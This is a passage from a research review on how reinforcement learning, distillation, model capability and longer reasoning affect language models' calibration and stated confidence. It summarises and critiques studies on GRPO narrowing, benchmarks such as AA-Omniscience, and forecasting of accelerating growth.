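After one step of this size, the probabilities are about 64.1%, 19.7% and 16.2%. The rare solution has lost probability, even though it is always right, because the common one was reinforced so much more. Random sampling adds to the effect, since a correct solution that doesn't appear in the group gets no direct reinforcement. The process slows as the wrong solutions disappear, so it doesn't necessarily leave only one response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) similarly says that training for average reward can leave much of a model's probability on single outputs.

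Narrowing makes a model overconfident on questions it gets wrong, but a model that always answers a question correctly should be certain of its answer. If every solution in a group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so the advantages are zero and GRPO makes no change. The model's certainty on problems it can never solve must therefore come from training on other problems. Ma and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network treats similar questions similarly, even though a small change in a question can make a right answer wrong. This could reasonably explain confident errors on unfamiliar questions, but they don't prove it.

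### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why methods that reward both accuracy and calibration tend to lose accuracy. Take one question and let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the response y. Let R(y) be 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be the confidence attached to it, between 0 and 1. The model's accuracy A is the average of R, and its overall confidence C is the average of φ. Training for accuracy moves probability toward right responses. In a small step of size ε, the probability of each response changes by

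ε × π(y) × (R(y) − A)

The effect on overall confidence is the sum of each change multiplied by φ(y), which equals ε × Cov(R, φ), where Cov is the covariance. When right responses have higher confidence than wrong ones, the covariance is positive and the step toward accuracy raises overall confidence. A model that is already overconfident needs to lower its confidence, so the accuracy and calibration objectives then conflict.

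The result is exact only if training can change the probability of each response independently, which it can't in a real network. More importantly, the result assumes that confidence is a property of the same text that earns the reward, so the model can lower its confidence only by writing different responses. If the model instead writes an answer and then a separate number for its confidence, training can change the number without changing the answer. Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, uses this by rewarding the answer and the number separately.

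The proof also treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target while training is changing it. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.9 in its right responses and 0.8 in its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 0.84, which is 0.44 too high. Now training moves 10 points of probability from wrong responses to right ones:

| | Accuracy | Overall confidence | Gap to old accuracy | Gap to new accuracy |
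|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| After | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The model looks slightly more overconfident when its confidence is compared with its old accuracy, but the gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy has shrunk by 9 points. This holds generally in this setting. A step that raises accuracy by one point raises confidence by only d points, where d is the difference between the average confidence in right and in wrong responses, and d can't be more than 1. The gradient conflict therefore can't explain why RLVR would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy on a question the model is being trained on.

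It helps explain why correcting overconfidence can reduce accuracy. In the reverse of the same example, a penalty that lowers confidence by making confident responses less likely would lower accuracy by 10 points for each point it lowered confidence. The confident responses are right slightly more often, so suppressing them mostly removes right answers.

### Does the algorithm matter?

If the narrowing comes from the course of training, the details of the algorithm could matter. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found a case in which one step of GRPO, the division by the standard deviation, made predictions overconfident. They trained models to predict the probability of events with random outcomes and scored each prediction with the logarithmic score, which rewards honest probabilities. In a simulation with 20 types of event, GRPO pushed predictions to 1% when the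 true probability was below one half and to 99% when it was above, giving an ECE of 0.239. GRPO without the division had an ECE of 0.005 or less, as did PPO and RLOO.

An invented example shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and the three predictions in a group are 70%, 80% and 90%. The second and third columns show each prediction's logarithmic score relative to the group average, and the last two show the expected advantage.

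| Prediction | If it happens | If it doesn't | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.128 | +0.501 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.096 | +0.023 | +0.08 |
| 90% | +0.123 | −0.597 | −0.021 | +0.70 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the honest prediction of 80% does best. But the scores are much more spread out when the event doesn't happen, with a standard deviation of 0.454, compared with 0.103 when it does. Dividing by the larger number shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so 90% becomes the best prediction. The imbalance grows as the predictions become more extreme.

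Bereket and Leskovec confirmed the effect with Qwen3-4B, which they trained to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The model trained with GRPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.292, compared with at most 0.040 for models trained with the alternatives, and was about as accurate.

The finding doesn't apply directly to mathematics, where the correct answer is fixed. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it changes how much weight each problem gets but not which solutions to that problem rank highest.

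In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on mathematics problems without the division, and confidence still became less informative. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and measured confidence by the average log-probability per token. They calculated the AUROC separately for each problem, so that differences in difficulty couldn't inflate it, and averaged the results. This average fell steadily as accuracy rose during training.

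Their explanation begins by rewriting the GRPO update. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of a solution and G the number of solutions in the group. Then the update without division pushes up the sum of (R − average R) × ℓ over the group, which equals

(1/G) × the sum over all pairs i, j of (R_i − R_j) × (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)

Pairs of solutions with the same reward drop out of GRPO's objective. For each pair of a right and a wrong solution, GRPO raises the right one's log-probability relative to the wrong one's, and it does so equally strongly whether or not the right one is already more likely. A large lead in log-probability for the right solution in one pair can therefore make up for the wrong solution being more likely in others. For example, if the right solution's lead in three pairs changes from 0.1 each to 1.0, −0.1 and −0.1, the total rises from 0.3 to 0.8, but the right solution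 is now more likely in only one pair instead of all three.

Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that improving the GRPO objective doesn't guarantee a better ordering. This is weaker than their conclusion that the harm is inevitable for any algorithm that considers only rewards. Experiments are needed to tell whether the ordering actually gets worse, and the programming results of Ma and colleagues show that discrimination can improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decline they observed occurs because GRPO overfits easy problems and makes the model more confident in both right and wrong solutions.

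### Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

Distillation can also raise a model's confidence. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model calculates the probabilities it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this transfers the teacher's certainty to a student that lacks the evidence for it.

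The first is that the student can't reproduce the teacher's chance of success, because that depends on information the student doesn't have. Suppose the teacher would succeed 95% of the time with one set of notes and 25% with another, and both are equally common. The best guess for a student that can't see the notes is the average, 60%. The leftover error is the variance of the teacher's success rate across notes. This error doesn't cause overconfidence by itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that the average equals the student's own success rate, in which case a student that learned the average would be calibrated.

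The second proposition is that the teacher's responses vary less than the student's. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and information about the solution reduces it by exactly as much as that information reveals about the response. For example, if the student is equally likely to use any of four methods to solve a problem, its choice of method has an entropy of 2 bits. If the teacher's notes show which method to use, the entropy of the teacher's choice is zero. The training objective heavily penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher, so the student's choices should narrow too. The drop in the teacher's entropy follows mathematically, but the effect on the student depends on how training behaves.

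The third proposition explains the bias toward overconfidence. Developers choose the teacher's extra information to help it succeed, giving it correct solutions or successful attempts. On average, the teacher therefore succeeds more often than the student would alone, so a student that learns the teacher's success rate will overestimate its own. The proof is short because it assumes that the information helps, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. The proposition is also about success rates, so it applies to stated confidence only if the teacher's stated confidence reflects its chance of success.

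The cause may be simpler in some of the experiments. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the worked example in the teacher's prompt could end with a stated confidence of 1.0. The teacher may have copied that number without estimating its chance of success, and the student may then have learned it. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD, replaces the number with the student's measured success rate.

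They tested SDFT and a second method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses the model's own successful attempts as the extra information. The table gives the average stated confidence, then the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points).

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.897 (58.7) | 0.972 (48.1) | 0.935 (12.9) |
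| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (32.4) | 0.996 (32.0) | 0.973 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 0.831 (49.3) | 0.882 (43.0) | 0.949 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (36.7) | 0.981 (30.5) | 0.985 (30.5) |

Confidence rose in all eight cases, but accuracy rose more, so the overconfidence gap shrank each time. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as widening, which contradicts their own figures. On science questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1 points, from 31.0% to 49.1%, but the model was still far overconfident.

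Higher confidence can make right answers harder to tell from wrong ones if the model becomes almost equally confident in all of them. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on tool use was 0.996, and the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This measure gives no credit for ties, so the drop largely reflects the model stating almost the same confidence every time. On science questions, the same measure rose from 0.307 to 0.387.

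The clearest evidence that a model's confidence can grow without its capability comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on one task and tested them on another. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on chemistry questions fell from 33.8% to 32.9% while its confidence rose from 0.831 to 0.903, widening its overconfidence gap from 49 to 57 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the chemistry questions rose from 30.9% to 36.7%, but its confidence rose slightly more, from 0.897 to 0.961.

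## Are more capable models better or worse calibrated?

More capable models look better calibrated on some measures and worse on others. They answer more factual questions correctly and make better yes-or-no forecasts. But they aren't consistently more likely to respond "I don't know" when they lack the answer, and they can do worse than weaker models at forecasting how large a fast-growing quantity will get.

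### Early evidence from larger models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then asked it whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Larger models judged their own answers better, and they improved further when they saw several of their own attempts before judging one. Larger models were also better calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

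That trend may not hold for other measures of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so comparisons of those models rely mostly on written output, such as answers, abstentions and stated confidence.

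### Knowing more and abstaining less

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows without web search or other tools, and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, a question about the energy content of coal coke requires an answer to one decimal place, so 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

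The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully correct, including abstentions.

The table converts published results into counts per 100 questions. The first four rows come from the launch in November 2025 and the next two from September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1. The last row is from the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a newer question set.

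| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |

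Jackson and colleagues found that general capability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. At launch, GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. Only 3 of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, had a better net score than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast.

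Knowledge follows model size more closely than reliability does. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that size and accuracy were strongly related among open-weight models, and attributed Claude Fable 5's lead in June 2026 mainly to its accuracy. But the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), noted that larger models were not always more reliable.

Claude 4.1 Opus, the leading model at the time, got 36% of questions right and 31% wrong. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% right and 12% wrong, even though the new version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy. But the leader's hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions it didn't get right, rose from 48% to about 57%. Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors because it knows far more, but when it fails to give the right answer, it is no more likely than Claude 4.1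 Opus to decline to answer.

When a model becomes more willing to answer, extra wrong answers can cancel a gain in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5, so its net score did not change. Anthropic reported a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

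Other models decline to answer much more often. On the current leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. At that rate, a model could match Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 43 with 46 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Someone who can check the answers might still prefer Claude Fable 5.1, with 67 right and 24 wrong, while someone who can't might prefer the more cautious model.

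Less capable models can also be cautious. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%.

### Why the hallucination rate does not measure calibration

The hallucination rate depends heavily on how sure a model has to be before it answers, which is a separate matter from whether its confidence is accurate. Take an invented model that is perfectly calibrated on 100 questions. It has 95% confidence in its answers to 40 of them, 60% in another 30 and 10% in the last 30. Its results depend on which questions it chooses to answer:

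| Answers when confidence is at least | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 2 | 3% | 36 |
| 50% | 56 | 14 | 32% | 42 |
| 0% | 59 | 41 | 100% | 18 |

The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in every row, but its hallucination rate ranges from 3% to 100%. The 50% threshold gives the best net score, as expected when a wrong answer loses 1 point. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by making it more cautious, without improving its estimates of its own accuracy.

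The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and abstains on 9 questions. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 57%. If it then learns the answers to five of the questions it skipped, it still makes 12 errors, but the rate rises to 12/16, or 75%.

This affects the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. The model with 79 right and 12 wrong would get 10.04 index points from these two parts. If it answered one more question correctly and made no new errors, its total would fall to 10.00. The net score, by contrast, always rises with an extra right answer.

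### Stated confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions released in early 2025, requires models to state their confidence with each answer. The leading models of the time got fewer than one in ten right and had calibration errors above 70%. They were overconfident, but two features of the test complicate comparisons with later models.

One is that the test consists mainly of questions that leading models had failed. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test made up only of those 200 questions, the model would have 80% confidence and no right answers. A later model whose answers weren't used to select the questions would look better calibrated on the same test, even if it were no better at judging its own answers. Jackson and colleagues also used leading models' results to make AA-Omniscience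 hard enough, so the same caution applies there.

Higher accuracy also lowers the maximum possible overconfidence, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 59.1% of the questions correctly, up from 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. Its average confidence can therefore exceed its accuracy by at most 41 percentage points, compared with more than 90 for the early models.

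A model whose stated confidence never changes can look overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If its stated confidence is always 90%, it is 60 points overconfident on a test where it gets 30% right and 8 points underconfident on one where it gets 98% right. Showing real improvement would therefore require comparing discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC, for example), on questions that are similarly difficult for each model.

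### Forecasting growth that may stop

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models make worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then reverse, such as infections in an epidemic or house prices in a bubble. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

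For each question, a model gave five values that it expected the outcome to fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The researchers joined these into a full probability distribution and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less. The term in square brackets is 1 if z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all values of z, and a lower total is better.

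The researchers then calculated a rank correlation between capability and forecast quality. A value of 1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

The first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Computer players competed in each game until it was stopped partway through. The models then received a written report on the state of the world and forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury, territory or population at seven future points. The correlation was +0.67 at the nearest point and −0.42 at the furthest, where the 95% confidence interval (−0.72 to −0.02) only just excluded zero.

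The trend was negative for the four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the two that rarely do (number of technologies and overall score). But only the treasury result, −0.46, was statistically significant by itself. Treasuries were especially unstable and fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games. The correlation across the other three quantities that often fall was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

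### The simulated epidemics and their control

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infections grow exponentially until a public health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%, then peak and decline. They gave the language models 60 days of rising numbers, without saying what the numbers represented, and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62, with an interval from −0.83 to −0.26.

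In a control test, the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall, and the correlation was +0.61 (interval +0.30 to +0.82). An appendix describes the control's correlation as close to zero, but in either case more capable models did no worse on it. A sudden fall alone therefore does not reverse the usual advantage of capability. The researchers conclude that the reversal also requires accelerating growth. More capable models detect the exponential pattern and project it further, so their forecasts miss by more when it ends.

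The experiment includes no epidemic that keeps growing. Merrill and colleagues argue that adding one would reveal little, but it would show how much the same projections improve a model's score when growth continues. Because the unlabeled numbers always turn down, projecting the trend can only hurt the score. The result measures how much a mistaken projection hurts, but it is weaker evidence about whether projecting the trend was unreasonable given what the models had seen.

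### Why a yes-or-no score reverses the trend

More capable models looked better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether a treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. The correlation between capability and the Brier score was +0.45. Merrill and colleagues also turned the numerical forecasts for the four unstable quantities into probabilities of exceeding one threshold, the median outcome. The correlation was +0.50 for those probabilities and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the difference.

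One set of forecasts can produce opposite rankings. In an invented example, two models forecast the number of infections, and the actual number is 100. The yes-or-no question is whether there will be more than 1,000.

| Forecast | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 100, 50% chance of 2,000 | 0.25 | 475 |
| 80% chance of 100, 20% chance of 100,000 | 0.04 | 3,996 |

The second model has the better Brier score because it gave only a 20% chance to the wrong side of the threshold. But its CRPS is much worse because the CRPS, unlike the Brier score, also depends on how far beyond 1,000 the model's alternative was, and 0.2² × 99,900 is much larger than 0.5² × 1,900.

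Both scores are proper, and which one to use depends on the decision. A single threshold is enough for a hospital that only needs to know whether it will run out of beds, but a hospital deciding how many beds to add needs to know how large an outbreak might get. Merrill and colleagues point out that the main forecasting benchmarks for language models use only yes-or-no questions or thresholds, so they would miss this failure. They recommend adding a score that covers the whole distribution.

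### Separating size from post-training

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so we can't tell from a correlation across them what the cause is. The trend also held among ten OpenAI models alone, with a correlation of −0.80 on the unstable game quantities. Among five Anthropic models the correlation was −0.82, but with so few models it was not statistically significant.

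Merrill and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model continued the number sequences ten times, and the researchers scored the spread of the continuations. This avoids any errors from asking for five values and joining them up.

Greater model size and post-training each made forecasts worse at the longest horizon on 100 new simulated epidemics, and the two effects reinforced each other. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It did not increase the error that much on any series in a control set of straight lines without a fall.

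This is the best evidence that size itself contributes, because it compares models from the same family on the same data. It doesn't show which part of post-training worsens calibration, since the post-trained versions went through several kinds of training. It also covers only one family, and a fairly old one.

### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The negative trend also appeared in historical data without labels. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas after 2005, and −0.59 for consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers chose these cases because the growth had ended, so the results don't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

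Merrill and colleagues ran a fairer test on measles, using every American season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data (1,339 combinations of state and season) rather than selecting only severe ones. The models received the first 12 weeks of case counts from each season. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and about −0.4 for forecasts 16 and 20 weeks ahead. The Brier score showed a positive trend at both longer horizons for all nine thresholds the researchers used.

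The measles result is sensitive to three Mistral models that ranked low on capability but forecast well. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks was only −0.20 and no longer statistically significant. Influenza showed no negative trend, perhaps because its outbreaks grow less explosively.

Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Adding a sentence that said the numbers tracked a communicable disease changed the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The COVID-19 change may partly reflect memory, because recent models were trained on a lot of text about how the pandemic developed.

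The models correctly identified the hyperinflation crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, but this knowledge made no difference to their forecasts. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still extended the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

### Worse forecasts without more overconfidence

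Merrill and colleagues' calibration figures don't fully fit their description of the failure as overcommitment to growth. If a model's 90% values are calibrated, 90% of outcomes should fall below them. In the measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, only 21% did on average across the models, so case counts were usually above the 90% values. More capable models gave higher upper values, which brought the share closer to 90% (the correlation between capability and the share was +0.54). The same was true of the game forecasts made furthest ahead, where the average share was 61% and the correlation was +0.53.

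More capable models also expressed more uncertainty, giving wider ranges between their 10% and 90% values in both the games and the measles data. In the upper part of their forecasts, they were better calibrated in the ordinary sense even though their CRPS was worse.

This is possible because calibration at a given percentile depends on how often outcomes fall below a value, while the CRPS also depends on how far away they are. A model that slightly underestimates most seasons can score better than one that gets the frequencies right but overshoots a few seasons by a factor of a thousand. Merrill and colleagues say that the overshoots that worsen the score most happen in the more common, routine cases. That doesn't fit the coverage figure for measles, where the average model's 90% value was too high in only about a fifth of cases. The figures suggest that a minority of very large overshoots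 account for much of the poor scores.

The tests also leave out today's best models, including the Claude Fable and Gemini 4 models. The most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so the trend may have changed since.

### Trends by measure

| What researchers measured | Trend as capability rises | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability a model gives to its own answer being true | Better with size | Results from 2022, with at most 52 billion parameters |
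| Agreement among repeated direct answers from base models | No correlation with accuracy | Open models only, none larger than 72 billion parameters |
| Net score on factual questions | Large gains by the leading models | Combines knowledge with willingness to abstain |
| Hallucination rate | No consistent trend | Depends on the threshold for answering, and can rise as a model learns |
| Overconfidence on very hard questions | Its maximum falls as accuracy rises | May shrink without better discrimination |
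| Yes-or-no forecasts (Brier score) | Better | Ignores how extreme a mistaken forecast was |
| Long-range forecasts of accelerating growth (CRPS) | Worse | A few huge errors can dominate, and most of the real cases were chosen because growth had stopped |
| Share of outcomes below the 90% forecast | Closer to 90% | Reported only for the games and measles |

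## Does longer reasoning make a model's confidence more reliable?

Longer reasoning tends to make a model's stated confidence more reliable when it helps the model work out the answer. When the model lacks the facts it needs, longer reasoning can raise its confidence without improving its accuracy. Studies of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, have reached opposite conclusions partly because they used different kinds of questions.

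### Evidence that reasoning helps

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) and four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each answer, they chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). By the paper's count, the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

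That count leaves out a fourth exception in the full results. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105 on mathematics questions, compared with 0.094 for its ordinary counterpart. The figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical to three decimal places on every set of questions, which suggests a copying error.

The finding for Qwen3 also held in a separate test in which models gave their confidence only in words. Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode cut its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Both modes use the same model, so differences in training can't explain the improvement.

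Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the gains either. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4, but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

### What happens without backtracking

Yoon and colleagues think the benefit comes from considering alternatives and backtracking. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. Its answer was Cleisthenes, and its confidence fell when its reasoning raised Pericles as an alternative and rose again when it ruled him out.

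To test this explanation, they had GPT-4.1 edit the model's reasoning, then gave the edited text back to the model and asked for an answer and a confidence level. One edit kept only the steps that supported the final answer. Another removed expressions of doubt such as "maybe". These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning given to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
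| No expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without alternatives and backtracking, the model was just as accurate, but its ECE almost quadrupled and its AUROC fell. Removing expressions of doubt worsened the ECE but improved the AUROC. Without them, the model gave nearly every answer either 95% or 65% confidence, and the 65% answers were mostly wrong.

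The experiment shows that the model's confidence depends on what its reasoning contains. It gives weaker evidence that considering alternatives makes that confidence more reliable, because the edit left a one-sided argument for the answer, which could raise any reader's confidence.

Making reasoning models reason for longer, by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, didn't reliably improve their calibration. But non-reasoning models became better calibrated when given three examples of exploratory reasoning. For instance, GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

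### Evidence that reasoning adds overconfidence

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. On hard questions, the models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The study had no ordinary chat models for comparison, so it does not establish whether reasoning caused this overconfidence.

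The researchers also varied how much o3-mini and Claude reasoned. They write in their abstract that deeper reasoning made the models more overconfident, but on average calibration improved. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little, and the ECE rose by more than accuracy did.

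The abstract's claim has better support from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. However, this selection leaves out every question that longer reasoning helped the models answer correctly. If confidence in right answers rose just as much, confidence would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones at least as well as before.

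Mei and colleagues then tried introspection, in which a model reads the reasoning in a new session and rates its confidence in the answer again. When the prompt told the models to look for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, but Claude became more overconfident. On one chemistry question that all three got wrong, o3-mini lowered its confidence from 95% to 75% after looking for flaws, while Claude raised its confidence from 90% to 95%. Asking for flaws may also improve an overconfident model's ECE just by lowering its confidence in every answer, including the right ones.

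### Does a model lock in its first answer?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that a model commits to an answer early and then writes reasoning that supports it. In one of their trap questions, a frog climbs 3 meters up a 10-meter wall each day and slips back 2 meters each night. A model that starts from a net gain of 1 meter a day may settle on ten days, although the frog reaches the top on day eight. In their mathematical model, each further reasoning step makes the first answer look better supported, so confidence rises while accuracy stays the same. This conclusion follows from their assumption that reasoning never changes the answer.

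They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trap questions with four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. Adding their overconfidence gap to the accuracy gives the average confidence:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 |

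Overconfidence was greatest with no reasoning. From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so on many questions the model can't have been stuck with its first answer. Only the change from light to medium reasoning fits the hypothesis, and with so few questions it could be due to chance.

The reported ECEs, from 0.015 to 0.104, also can't be right if they describe the same answers, because an ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Only 42% of the responses were usable. The researchers tested a 70-billion-parameter model only without reasoning, so all the evidence about longer reasoning comes from the 8-billion-parameter model.

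*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) better supports a related idea, that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer. In 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model would stand by its answer or abstain than to whether the answer was right. This doesn't show that the model committed early. The model also had the same reasoning in context when it stated its confidence and when it decided whether to abstain, which may account for part of the link between the two.

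### Missing knowledge and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models seem to be less willing to say "I don't know". In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary and reasoning models from the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. The reasoning models were more accurate and better calibrated on mathematics and science. But on the factual question sets SimpleQA and FreshQA, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had worse ECEs than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 itself was better calibrated than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

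Across the two factual sets, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, and the reasoning model left 76. On the questions that only the reasoning model attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%.

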